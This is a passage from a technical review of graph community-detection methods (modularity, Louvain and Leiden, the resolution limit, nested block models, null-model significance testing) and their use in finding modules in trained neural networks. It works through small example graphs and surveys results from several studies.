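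The *k*-means step also starts from random centres. Filan and colleagues normally used ten starts, but used 100 for large image classifiers because the results were less stable. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) describes a similar method for *Q*, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that contains each edge weight minus its expected value.

### Louvain and Leiden

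The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, does not need the number of modules in advance. It builds them from the bottom up:

1. Put every node in its own module.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time and move each to the neighbouring module that raises *Q* most, or leave it if no move helps. Continue until no single move raises *Q*.
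3. Collapse each module into one node, adding up the edge weights between modules.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until *Q* stops rising.

Each decision is cheap because the gain depends on only a few numbers. Joining modules *a* and *b*, either of which may be a single node, changes *Q* by

Δ*Q* = *w<sub>ab</sub>*/*m* − *K<sub>a</sub>K<sub>b</sub>*/2*m*²,

where *w<sub>ab</sub>* is the edge weight between them. At the start, joining two nodes at the outer corners of a triangle gains 0.102, joining an outer corner to the corner that holds the connecting edge gains 0.082, and joining the two ends of the connecting edge gains only 0.051. Once the triangles have formed, merging them would change *Q* by −0.357, so the algorithm stops. Blondel and colleagues divided a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the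 nodes.

Louvain can return modules whose parts have no connection to each other inside the module, as Traag, Waltman and van Eck showed in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018). This defect had gone largely unnoticed for a decade. It can occur when the only node linking two halves of a module moves to another module because its connections there have become stronger. Each remaining node may still be best placed where it is, so no single move repairs the break. Once the algorithm collapses the module into one node, it can no longer separate the halves.

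In tests on six large networks, up to 16% of Louvain's modules were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that *Q* would rise if they were split. Running the algorithm again from its own result raised *Q* but produced more disconnected modules, so a division with a higher *Q* can still contain them. In a neural network, a disconnected module could lead a researcher to look for one function in two unrelated groups of neurons.

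Traag, Waltman and van Eck's Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before the collapse. Within each module, it starts again from single nodes and merges them into well-connected sub-modules. It picks at random among the mergers that raise the score, with a higher chance for those that raise it more. It then collapses the sub-modules instead of the whole modules, so later moves can still split a module.

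Every module that Leiden returns is connected. After enough iterations, it also reaches a partition in which moving any subset of a module would not improve the score. One iteration is not enough, since after the first, badly connected modules were more common with Leiden than with Louvain. Leiden was still about 1.6 to 20 times faster than Louvain on the six networks, partly because it revisits only nodes whose neighbourhood has changed. Both algorithms can optimise either *Q* or the Constant Potts Model, and Shilov and colleagues used Leiden with the latter.

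### The resolution limit

Even a perfect search can miss obvious modules if it maximises *Q*. Merging modules *a* and *b* adds *w<sub>ab</sub>* to the edge weight inside modules. The chance term changes from (*K<sub>a</sub>*² + *K<sub>b</sub>*²)/4*m*² to (*K<sub>a</sub>* + *K<sub>b</sub>*)²/4*m*², an increase of *K<sub>a</sub>K<sub>b</sub>*/2*m*². The gain is therefore the Δ*Q* that Louvain calculates, and it is positive whenever

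*K<sub>a</sub>K<sub>b</sub>* < 2*m* *w<sub>ab</sub>*.

The total edge weight *m* includes edges that connect to neither *a* nor *b*. If the rest of the graph grows while these two modules stay the same, the right-hand side eventually exceeds the left, and merging the modules raises *Q*. Fortunato and Barthélemy called this the resolution limit.

Take ten triangles in a ring, each joined to the next by one edge. There are 40 edges and each triangle has a total degree of 8. With every triangle as its own module,

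*Q* = 30/40 − 10 × (8/80)² = 0.650.

With neighbouring triangles merged in pairs, five of the ten connecting edges become internal, and

*Q* = 35/40 − 5 × (16/80)² = 0.675.

The triangles are the obvious modules, but grouping them in pairs scores higher. With seven triangles in the ring, keeping them separate would score higher, and with eight the two scores are equal.

If a single edge of weight 1 connects two modules, merging them raises modularity whenever both total degrees are below √(2*m*). This limit is about 4,500 in an unweighted graph with ten million edges, far above the total degree of a tightly connected group of six neurons. Merging two such groups joined by a single edge would raise modularity in any unweighted graph with more than 800 edges, if each group has all 15 possible internal edges and ten edges leading out. A suitable choice of edge weights can help, according to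 *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015), but the condition still depends on *m*.

Fortunato and Barthélemy found the problem in real data too. An earlier study had maximised *Q* on a graph of Amazon products with 2.46 million edges and found 1,684 modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of these were small enough that they could be mergers of smaller modules. In the nervous system of *C. elegans*, they first found four modules with a *Q* of 0.402. Searching again inside each gave 15 modules with a *Q* of 0.361. Maximising *Q* would rule out this finer division because its score is lower.

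### Why the Constant Potts Model escapes it

Under the Constant Potts Model, merging two modules raises the score only if

*w<sub>ab</sub>* > γ *n<sub>a</sub>n<sub>b</sub>*,

that is, if the density of edges between them is above γ. Nothing in this condition depends on the rest of the graph. Neighbouring triangles merge when γ is below 1/9 and stay apart when it is above, whether the ring has ten triangles or ten million.

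Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov made this precise. They call a score resolution-limit-free if any subset of the modules in a best partition is also a best partition of the subgraph those modules form. *Q* fails this test in the ring of ten. The best partition of the ring under *Q* merges the triangles in pairs, but each pair on its own is the two-triangle graph from the start of this section, and the best partition of that graph under *Q* separates the triangles.

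The user still has to choose γ, and the 2011 paper left open how to do so. In its tests on artificial networks, *Q* with a well-chosen resolution parameter did about as well as the Constant Potts Model, but the researchers could calculate good values only because they had built the communities themselves. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2007), Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues also found no principle for choosing the parameter in *Q*.

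A graph with both small and large modules may have no single good value for the resolution parameter. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that low settings merge small modules, high settings split large ones, and in some networks every setting does one or the other. They expect the same problem in other methods that optimise one quantity over the whole graph. Shilov and colleagues pooled the modules from all their settings because no single setting suited every mechanism. Researchers can also vary the parameter to look for nested levels of modules.

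### Choosing a score

The normalised cut is suitable for comparing networks of the same design that are divided into the same number of modules. It can't be used to choose that number, because the score usually rises as modules are added. It also favours modules of similar total degree. Five edges leaving a module add 0.25 to the score if the module's total degree is 20, but only 0.0025 if it is 2,000. Newman and Girvan point out that there is no reason to expect communities to be roughly equal in size.

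Tiny disconnected groups cause the opposite problem. A group with no outside edges adds nothing to the normalised cut, so a division into 11 tiny isolated groups and one module containing the rest of the network gets a perfect score of 0. Filan and colleagues sometimes got scores near zero for this reason when they trained networks with a penalty on large weights. They did not think these scores reflected the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the score was clearly above zero. Calculating *Q* as well would reveal the problem, because a partition with nearly everything in one module has a *Q* close to 0.

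*Q* is convenient when the number of modules is unknown and the modules are large relative to the graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy advise checking each module for further divisions, but this check is not fully reliable because it leaves out the module's links to other modules.

The Constant Potts Model is the better choice for small groups in a very large graph, but it works less well on graphs that connect only adjacent layers. A fully connected group with ten neurons in each of two adjacent layers has edges between 53% of its pairs. A group with ten neurons in each of ten consecutive layers has edges between only 18%, because most pairs are in the same layer or in non-adjacent ones. At γ = 0.3 the first group would count as a module and the second would not, even though both have every connection between adjacent layers.

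## Finding modules inside modules

The scores described so far rank single partitions. Hierarchical modularity requires at least two partitions, a coarse one and a fine one, with every fine module inside a single coarse module. Researchers find these levels by merging nodes into a tree, repeating Louvain's aggregation step, sweeping the resolution parameter, or fitting a nested block model. A tree-building algorithm returns a tree for any data, even random data, so the levels need to be checked separately.

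### Three things called hierarchy

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for three different patterns in neural networks:

- **Containment:** small modules lie inside larger ones, as in hierarchical modularity.
- **Order of computation:** later parts use the outputs of earlier parts. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, call layered networks "hierarchically structured" in this sense. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which looks for the structure of known Boolean tasks in trained networks, places one sub-function above another if it takes the other's output as its input.
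- **General and specific concepts:** a poodle is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal.

A network can have one of these without the others. For instance, curve detectors may use the outputs of edge detectors without either group being a sub-module of the other.

Depending on the graph, other patterns can look like hierarchical modularity. Features for "poodle" are active mostly when features for "dog" are, so a graph of co-activation may contain nested modules that reflect how concepts overlap in the data rather than how the network computes. In a graph of weights, a block of adjacent layers can look like a coarse module, as probably happened when Filan and colleagues divided their networks in two.

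### A small graph with two levels

An example graph contains four triangles, A, B, C and D. Two edges join A to B, two join C to D, and one joins B to C. Each node has at most one of these joining edges. The graph has 17 edges in total, and the node degrees sum to 8 in each of A and D and to 9 in each of B and C.

With each triangle as its own module,

*Q* = 12/17 − (8² + 9² + 9² + 8²)/34² ≈ 0.455.

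With A and B in one module and C and D in another,

*Q* = 16/17 − 2 × (17/34)² ≈ 0.441.

A search for the highest *Q* returns the four triangles and gives no sign that they form two pairs.

### Merging nodes into a tree

Agglomerative clustering builds all the levels at once:

1. Put every node in its own cluster.
2. Merge the two closest clusters.
3. Repeat step 2 until one cluster remains.

The record of mergers is a tree called a dendrogram. Cutting it at any height gives a partition, and partitions cut from the same tree always nest. But a tree for 12 nodes contains 12 partitions, from 12 clusters down to one, and the researcher still has to decide which matter.

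The result depends on the definition of "closest". Ward's method describes each node by a list of numbers and merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. Merging clusters *a* and *b* costs

*n<sub>a</sub>n<sub>b</sub>*/(*n<sub>a</sub>* + *n<sub>b</sub>*) × ‖*v̄<sub>a</sub>* − *v̄<sub>b</sub>*‖²,

where *n* is the number of nodes in a cluster and *v̄* is their average list.

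*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) appears to be the first direct attempt to extract nested modules from a trained network. Watanabe trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to predict the prices of three vegetables. For each hidden neuron, the method lists the correlation of its activation with every input and every output, which gives 206 numbers per neuron in the digit network (14 × 14 pixels and ten outputs). Two neurons with exactly opposite correlations count as having the same role, so the method flips signs to align the lists as far as possible before using Ward's method to cluster the neurons.

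Watanabe displayed the digit network at 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One of the four clusters correlated with dark pixels where a 6 would be drawn and with light pixels where a 7 would be. Its activity tended to rise with the output for "6" and fall with the output for "7". Another of the four split into three at 8 clusters, each with a different pattern of correlations with the digit outputs. One of those three split in two at 16 clusters. One part had almost the same role as its parent, and the other correlated only weakly with every output (below 0.2 in absolute value). That last split seems to separate neurons by the strength of their correlations rather than by role.

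In the price network, one coarse cluster had a seasonal pattern and correlated strongly with prices one month earlier and one, two and three years earlier. It divided into a part that mainly predicted taro and a part that affected taro, radish and carrot more equally.

These descriptions are readable but weak evidence of hierarchical modularity. The tree groups neurons with similar correlations, whether or not they are strongly connected to each other. Watanabe chose the numbers of clusters for ease of display, left statistical evaluation to future work, and did not ablate the clusters.

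A statistical test is needed because hierarchical clustering can suggest groups where there are none. For example, four neurons described by one number each, 0, 1, 2 and 3, are evenly spaced, so they have no clusters. Ward's method still pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and each merge adds 0.5 to the within-cluster sum of squares. Joining the two pairs then adds 4, and this eightfold jump looks like a boundary between two groups.

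Some researchers build a tree without claiming that the network is hierarchical. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs Louvain 100 times, counts how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community, and builds a tree by applying Ward's method to the counts. It then keeps a single partition from the tree, so the tree only averages out the randomness of Louvain.

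### Repeating Louvain's aggregation

Each time Louvain collapses its modules and starts another pass, it produces a coarser partition. Meunier and colleagues treated these intermediate partitions as levels of the hierarchy. Their network had 1,808 small brain regions as nodes, with links between the 8,000 pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated while volunteers rested with their eyes closed.

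They described in detail the volunteer whose modules were most similar to everyone else's. The first pass of Louvain gave 57 modules. By the third and last pass, these had merged into eight large modules of more than ten regions each, along with some smaller ones. The five largest divided very unevenly:

| Module | Regions | Sub-modules | Sizes of the largest sub-modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central (movement and touch) | 239 | 11 | 115, 96, 8 |
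| Parieto-frontal | 138 | 10 | 115, 3, 3 |
| Medial occipital (primary vision) | 132 | 1 | 132 |
| Lateral occipital (secondary vision) | 101 | 1 | 101 |
| Fronto-temporal | 89 | 24 | 19, 8, 6 |

The two visual modules did not divide. Of the 47 sub-modules in the table, 36 contain four regions or fewer, so the figure of 57 overstates how rich the hierarchy is.

Across the 18 volunteers, *Q* at the top level averaged 0.604, compared with 0.303 for random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges. Meunier and colleagues reran the algorithm 100 times on one volunteer's network, visiting the nodes in a different order each time. They compared the first-pass partitions by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.89, against 0.44 for a comparable random network, so the fine modules are reproducible. But a graph with eight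 modules and only random connections inside them could also have a higher *Q* than a fully random graph, so the higher *Q* does not show that the modules contain smaller modules.

The number of passes Louvain makes is not a reliable count of levels. Meunier and colleagues point out that it makes several passes even on random graphs. They also tested it on artificial networks of 640 nodes with three built-in levels, of 64, 16 and 4 modules. Louvain accurately found the levels with 64 and 16 modules but never the one with 4, because dividing the network into 4 modules gives a lower *Q* than dividing it into 16. In 14 of 100 runs at one setting, it returned an extra level that nearly duplicated the 16 modules.

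The four triangles cause the same problem. Once Louvain has formed them, merging A with B would lower *Q* by 0.007, so the algorithm stops without finding the pairs.

### Sweeping the resolution parameter

Coarser levels become visible if one changes the resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the chance term in *Q*. For the four triangles, the scores are:

- all 12 nodes in one module: 1 − γ
- two modules: 0.941 − 0.5γ
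- four modules: 0.706 − 0.251γ

One module scores highest when γ is very small. Two modules take over at γ = 0.12, and four at γ = 0.94. Above 3.8, triangles B and C begin to break up. The Constant Potts Model gives the same sequence at different values:

| Best division | γ in *Q* | γ in the Constant Potts Model |
|---|---|---|
| One module | below 0.12 | below 0.03 |
| Two pairs of triangles | 0.12 to 0.94 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
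| Four triangles | 0.94 to 3.8 | 0.22 to 1 |
| Smaller pieces | above 3.8 | above 1 |

A plateau is a range of γ over which the same partition stays best. Merging two groups raises *Q* only if γ is below the ratio of the actual edge weight between them to the weight expected by chance. A and B have 2 edges between them, compared with 8 × 9/34 = 2.12 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.94. The two pairs of triangles have 1 edge between them, compared with 8.5 expected, a ratio of 0.12. One node of triangle B has 2 edges to the other two nodes, compared with 0.53 expected, a ratio of 3.8.

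The lower end of a plateau thus depends on how strongly the modules connect to each other, and the upper end on how strongly each module is connected internally. A plateau is wide when the gap between these strengths is large, so *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) treats a wide plateau as a sign of clear-cut communities. The example has two wide plateaus because its connections, relative to chance, are strong within triangles, moderate within pairs and weak between pairs. In *Analysis of the structure of complex networks at different resolution levels*, the most persistent partitions of artificial networks matched the levels built into them.

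Suppose instead that the graph is flat, with one edge joining each pair of triangles, six in all. The best division then goes directly from one module to four at γ = 0.44. Dividing the triangles into two pairs never scores higher than both alternatives, and pairing A with B is no better than pairing A with C or D.

This contrast is less clear in real data because small irregularities create plateaus too. If the flat graph gains one extra edge between A and B, a division into three modules (A and B together, C alone, and D alone) becomes best for γ between 0.47 and 0.76, and the two pairs become best between 0.42 and 0.47. *Automatic detection of multilevel communities* (2022) warns that large plateaus are almost always stable, while small ones may be real or due to randomness.

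The width of a plateau also depends on how one measures it. In the original example, if width is the difference between the end points, the plateau for four triangles is 3.4 times as wide as the one for two pairs. If width is their ratio, the plateau for two pairs is twice as wide, because γ grows eightfold along it and fourfold along the other. The widest plateau can also depend on the scoring method. *Multi-resolution community detection based on generalized self-loop rescaling strategy* (2014) reports a test graph on which one method's widest plateau was for a different partition than that of two other methods. A wide plateau is therefore a reason to examine a partition further, and the researcher should check that it appears under more than one score.

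A sweep does not have to be a search for levels: Shilov and colleagues used theirs to collect candidate communities for ablation.

### Nested block models

A stochastic block model divides the nodes into blocks and specifies how many edges run between each pair of blocks. Apart from that, it places the edges at random. The best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the graph, measured in bits:

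Σ = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*A* | *e*, *b*) − log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*e*, *b*).

Here *b* assigns nodes to blocks, *e* is the table of edge counts and *A* is the graph. The first term is the information needed to pick out the actual graph from all those that fit the model, and the second is the information needed to describe the model. Adding blocks usually lowers the first term and raises the second.

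This approach protects against finding modules in noise. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) applies it to a graph of American college football teams linked by the games they played. The shortest description has ten blocks, which match the official conferences closely. After the edges are randomised, the shortest description has only one block.

A single-level model can miss obvious modules. In a graph of 64 separate cliques (groups in which every pair of nodes is linked) of ten nodes each, the shortest description has 32 blocks of two cliques. A table for 64 blocks would need 2,080 entries, against 528 for 32, and the extra entries would lengthen the description by more than the finer division would shorten it.

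Peixoto (2013), in *Hierarchical block structures and high-resolution model selection in large networks*, made the table cheaper by describing it with another block model:

1. Divide the nodes into blocks and count the edges between each pair of blocks.
2. Treat the blocks as the nodes of a smaller graph, with the counts as its edges, and divide them into larger blocks.
3. Repeat until a single block remains.
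4. Choose the blocks and the number of levels that make the total description shortest.

The one-level model is a special case of the nested model, so the nested model's best description of a network is never longer. *Local network growth* (2026) notes that an extra level is used only if it shortens the description. The nested model gives each of the 64 cliques its own block. The largest number of blocks it can detect among *N* nodes grows in proportion to *N*/log *N*, compared with √*N* for the one-level model. For the 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, ignoring constant factors, this raises the limit from hundreds of blocks to tens of thousands.

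The graph of four triangles has too few edges for Peixoto's model to support the structure that the plateaus suggest. In the simplest version of the model, with one block, the description only has to pick out 17 edges from 66 possible pairs of nodes, which takes 51.2 bits. With one block per triangle, the edges take 13.5 bits, the blocks 27.3 and the table 21.6, for a total of 62.4. Including the pairs of triangles as a second level would add another 3.7 bits. Two blocks, one for each pair of triangles, take 51.4 bits. The shortest description is therefore the one with no modules, by 0.2 bits over two blocks. A larger graph with the same pattern could justify the structure.

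*Multilevel compression of random walks on networks reveals hierarchical organization* (Rosvall and Bergstrom, 2010) also chooses levels by the shortest description, but it describes the path of a random walker instead of the edges. Its hierarchical map equation gives the average number of bits needed to describe each step. If walkers tend to stay inside modules, the same short codes can be reused for nodes in different modules. For a graph of 27 nodes, the average is 4.75 bits without modules, 3.57 with nine modules, and 3.48 with the nine grouped into three larger ones. The method adds levels only when they make the description shorter. Extra levels shortened the description of California's road network by 36% but gave no gain for the nervous system of *C. elegans*, where many links connect distant regions.

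No study appears to have fitted a nested block model to a trained neural network. In the closest work, Watanabe and colleagues fitted a flat model one layer at a time. Their model groups neurons that have similar probabilities of strong positive and strong negative connections to each neuron in the adjacent layers. It keeps the signs of the weights, which most weight graphs discard, but it cannot produce modules that span layers or contain smaller modules.

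### Checking whether the levels are real

*Hierarchical community structure in networks* (Schaub and Peel, 2020) gives a definition for testing any proposed hierarchy. For any two groups at the same level, all nodes in the first must have the same expected number of links to the second. Links inside a group can follow any pattern. The levels must nest, and none may be degenerate. A level is degenerate if other ways of merging the groups would do equally well.

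Nesting is evidence of hierarchy only if the method could have found modules that don't nest. A tree, Louvain's passes and a nested block model all force the levels to nest. A sweep that runs a separate search at each value of γ does not, so the researcher can check whether each fine module falls inside one coarse module. *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology* (2023) defines a measure of conflict that is zero only when a whole sequence of partitions nests perfectly. Modules in a small graph can nest by chance, but not often. Randomly dividing the 12 nodes of the example into four groups of three would produce groups that fit inside the two coarse modules once in 154 tries, on average. Repeating the sweep on randomised graphs gives a stricter comparison, because the search may find partly nested modules even there.

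Schaub and Peel check for degeneracy by adding slight noise to the densities of links between groups and seeing whether the same coarse grouping still fits. In the graph of 64 cliques, the grouping should stop fitting, because the cliques are interchangeable and any way of grouping them is arbitrary. Yet Peixoto's nested model returns a tree of several levels for this graph. The upper levels shorten the table of counts, which lets the model separate the cliques, but they do not correspond to any further structure. The block model's preference for extra levels is therefore not enough to establish a hierarchy. When Schaub and Peel applied their own method to networks with 64 equivalent groups, it generally found a single level.

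Each level also needs its own null model, because the error expected by chance depends on the coarser levels above it. Schaub and Peel measure error as the variation of certain eigenvectors of the graph within the proposed groups, which would be zero for a perfect level. Suppose a network has 27 fine groups that may form nine larger ones. The error expected by chance is 5.5 if there are no coarser levels, but only 4.5 if the 27 groups already form three very large ones. In that second case, a test that ignored the top level would count an error of 5 as better than chance, although it is worse than the 4.5 expected from the top level alone.

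A valid hierarchy may not be unique. Schaub and Peel construct graphs that two different hierarchies describe equally well, so no method could tell which one generated the data. Layered networks are prone to this ambiguity. One could first divide a network into layers and then divide each layer into modules, or first divide it into modules that span the layers and then divide each module by layer. Both hierarchies can end in the same small groups of neurons, but only the second has coarse modules that an interpreter could study separately from input to output.

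## Ruling out chance and unstable results

Every graph, even one with no communities, has a highest-scoring division. A modularity score therefore means little until the researcher compares it with scores from the same search on similar random networks. Very different divisions can also have nearly equal scores, so the researcher needs to check that repeated searches return roughly the same modules.

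### High scores in random graphs

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed how high chance alone can push *Q*. Take 200 nodes and link each pair with probability 0.02, which gives about 400 links. If someone divides the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group has about 8 internal links and *Q* is about 0. But there are so many possible divisions that some do far better, and one with about 36 internal links per group typically exists. Its score is

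*Q* ≈ 7 × 36/400 − 1/7 ≈ 0.49,

which is in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with clear communities.

For a random graph of *S* nodes with an average of *d* links each, Guimerà and colleagues approximate the highest score as

*Q*<sub>max</sub> ≈ (1 − 2/√*S*) (2/*d*)<sup>2/3</sup>.

In a very large random graph, chance alone can produce a *Q* of about 0.34 with ten links per node and 0.07 with 100, though the formula behind these figures was checked only on sparse graphs. A *Q* of 0.3 could therefore be unremarkable in a sparse graph but striking in a dense one, and deleting weak edges raises the score that chance can produce. The chance level also depends on how unequal the nodes' degrees are, according to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*. These results are for unweighted graphs, so for a graph of a neural network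 it is safer to generate random versions of the graph and search each one for its highest *Q*.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, studied how close other partitions come to the highest modularity, *Q*. In a graph of *k* equal, sparsely connected groups, merging two groups lowers *Q* by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, each of the 19 links between neighbours can either separate two modules or lie inside one, so there are 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 ways to combine neighbouring groups. Many of these score close to the maximum. With more links between groups, there are even more combinations. The best partition therefore becomes harder to find as a network gains more modules.

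Hierarchical graphs have at least as many near-ties. In the earlier example of four triangles, *Q* is 0.455 when each triangle is its own module, 0.448 when only A and B merge, and 0.441 when the triangles form two pairs. Those alternatives reveal the coarser level. In larger artificial hierarchies, however, Good and colleagues found that nearly all the high-scoring partitions mixed sub-modules from different levels. They also expect more near-ties in most weighted graphs, and most graphs of neural networks are weighted.

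Near-ties matter partly because the partitions can differ in their largest modules, not just their smallest. Good and colleagues sampled many high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 links. They kept the largest modules of each partition and merged the rest into one group. Almost half of the disagreement between partitions remained when they kept only the two largest modules.

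### Scoring partitions or fitting a model

Peixoto (2021) argues that these problems require a different kind of method. He calls score maximisation descriptive and contrasts it with inference, which fits a statistical model of how the network arose. The nested block model is an inferential method. To choose between the two approaches, he suggests asking whether the modules would still be useful if the network turned out to be completely random, and using inference if they would not.

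Peixoto argues that a significance test does not fix the problems with a descriptive method. His example is a random graph with one small clique added. Its maximum *Q* is well above that of ordinary random graphs (*p* = 0.002), but only because of the clique, and the other communities in the best partition are meaningless. A low p-value is evidence about the graph as a whole and does not validate each module.

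Those who use scores descriptively reply that researchers have several legitimate reasons to divide graphs. *The many facets of community detection in complex networks* (Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of engineers who divide a circuit into parts of similar size with few wires between them, which saves wire however the circuit came about. Schaub and colleagues consider no approach best for every network. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) still lists modularity among the most widely used criteria.

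The two approaches also overlap. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, proved that maximising *Q* with a suitable resolution parameter is equivalent to fitting a simple block model by maximum likelihood. That model assumes all communities are statistically similar, and Newman cautions that the method may fail when they are not. Maximum likelihood can also fit groups to noise unless something penalises the extra detail, so the equivalence does not remove the problem of chance.

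A claim that training organised a network into modules needs a comparison with chance. A claim that only describes a group of neurons as isolated may not need one, because the weights of a trained network are known exactly. If only a few weak connections leave the group, it is isolated whether it arose by learning or by accident. But this requires a low level of outside connection in absolute terms, and the level in VGG-16's modules, with an n-cut/*k* of 0.65, is too high.

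Inferring modules with block models is also difficult in neural networks. Most common block models are for unweighted graphs, as Schaub and colleagues note, and they group nodes that connect to the rest of the graph in the same way. Neurons in one layer connect only to neighbouring layers, so an ordinary block model may just recover the layers. Researchers have mostly kept their modularity scores and compared them with null models instead.

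### What each null model holds fixed

A null model is a randomised version of the network or graph. The choice of null model determines which explanations a comparison can rule out.

| Null model | Held fixed | Randomised | What a better score than the null suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Layer sizes and the rule for drawing initial weights | All weights | Training or pruning made the network more modular, for whatever reason |
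| Weights shuffled within each layer | The weight values in each layer, including the number of zeros | Which neurons each weight connects | The arrangement of the weights matters, as well as their sizes |
| Edges rewired with degrees kept | Each node's degree | Which partners each node has | The modules are more than a by-product of some neurons having stronger connections than others |
| Module labels shuffled | The graph and the module sizes | Which nodes belong to which module | The partition is better than a random one |

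An untrained network is a weak comparison for a pruned one, because pruning makes the graph sparse and sparse graphs score as more modular by chance. Shuffling the pruned network's weights corrects for this but evens out the neurons' degrees. If training leaves some neurons with much stronger connections than others, the shuffled networks lose that difference, which can raise or lower their modularity scores.

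Rewiring usually preserves each node's number of edges by picking two edges between the same pair of layers, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, replacing them with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*, and repeating this many times. This has no effect on an unpruned layer, where every possible edge already exists. There, one can add a small amount to the weights of *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* and subtract the same amount from those of *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*, which leaves the total edge weight at each of the four nodes unchanged.

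Comparing a graph's groups with groups made by shuffling the labels cannot show that the graph has modules, because a search optimised the original groups but not the shuffled ones. The random graph of 200 nodes would pass this test easily, since its best groups have 36 internal links each and random groups have 8. Shuffled labels are useful once the modules are fixed, for testing something the search did not optimise, such as whether ablating a module does more harm than ablating a random set of neurons of the same size.

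### Calculating a p-value and a Z-score

The researcher generates *R* null networks, runs the same search with the same settings on each, and counts the number *b* that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *R*).

The added 1 counts the trained network itself, so *p* can never be zero. A network that beats all 50 of its shuffled copies has *p* = 1/51 ≈ 0.02, and one that beats all 100 has *p* ≈ 0.01. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that 19, 99 or 999 random copies make a test at the 5% level exact. Borderline results need more copies. Estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900, by the calculation in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*.

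The Z-score measures the distance from the null scores in standard deviations:

*Z* = (trained score − mean null score)/(standard deviation of the null scores).

For the normalised cut, where lower values indicate more modularity, a modular network has a negative *Z*. The Z-score can distinguish between two networks that both beat every shuffle, but it does not measure how modular a network is, because a tiny difference produces a huge *Z* if the null scores barely vary.

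### Reporting stability

To measure whether two searches agree, researchers commonly use the adjusted Rand index. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> be the numbers of node pairs that the first and second partitions place in the same module, *n*<sub>12</sub> the number that both do, and *N* the total number of pairs. The overlap expected by chance is *E* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*N*, and

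ARI = (*n*<sub>12</sub> − *E*)/((*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *E*).

Suppose one search divides six nodes into two triangles and another moves one node to the other group, giving groups of two and four. Then *n*<sub>1</sub> = 6, *n*<sub>2</sub> = 7, *n*<sub>12</sub> = 4 and *N* = 15, so *E* = 2.8 and the index is 1.2/3.7 ≈ 0.32. The two partitions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the score without the correction for chance would be 67%.

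Running the search with ten random seeds gives 45 pairs of partitions to compare, and a report should include both the average and the lowest index across those pairs. The index also falls when two partitions describe different levels of the same hierarchy. For example, the division into four triangles and the division into two pairs of triangles have an index of 0.42, even though each triangle lies entirely within one of the pairs. A low index is therefore a reason to check for nesting before calling the result unstable.

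Comparing networks trained from different seeds is harder. The fifth neuron in a layer of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in the same layer of another, so the index can't be applied directly to the hidden neurons. The inputs and outputs do correspond, so one can compare how the two partitions group them, or compare summaries such as the score and the module sizes.

A stable result can still be due to chance, because a random graph has accidental dense patches, and repeated searches may find the same ones each time. Peixoto makes a similar objection to combining many partitions into a consensus. Apparent stability also depends on the algorithm. Good and colleagues found that the average density of modules varied less than half as much across Louvain's partitions as across those from a slower search that explored more widely, so Louvain's results can look more stable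 than the data justify.

### Filan and colleagues' tests on image classifiers

Filan and colleagues made the most extensive early comparison of trained networks with null models. They divided each network into 12 modules by spectral clustering and compared its normalised cut with those of 50 shuffled copies, or 100 for the largest models. For most experiments, they trained five networks per setting and measured each before and after pruning 90% of its weights. Some networks used dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and others used a penalty on the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

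The table gives average scores for selected settings. The multilayer perceptrons and small convolutional networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the VGG networks classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Untrained | Trained | Shuffled | Beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Plain | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
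| | Dropout | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| | Dropout, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network | Plain | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 10.90–10.95 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
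| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Plain | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
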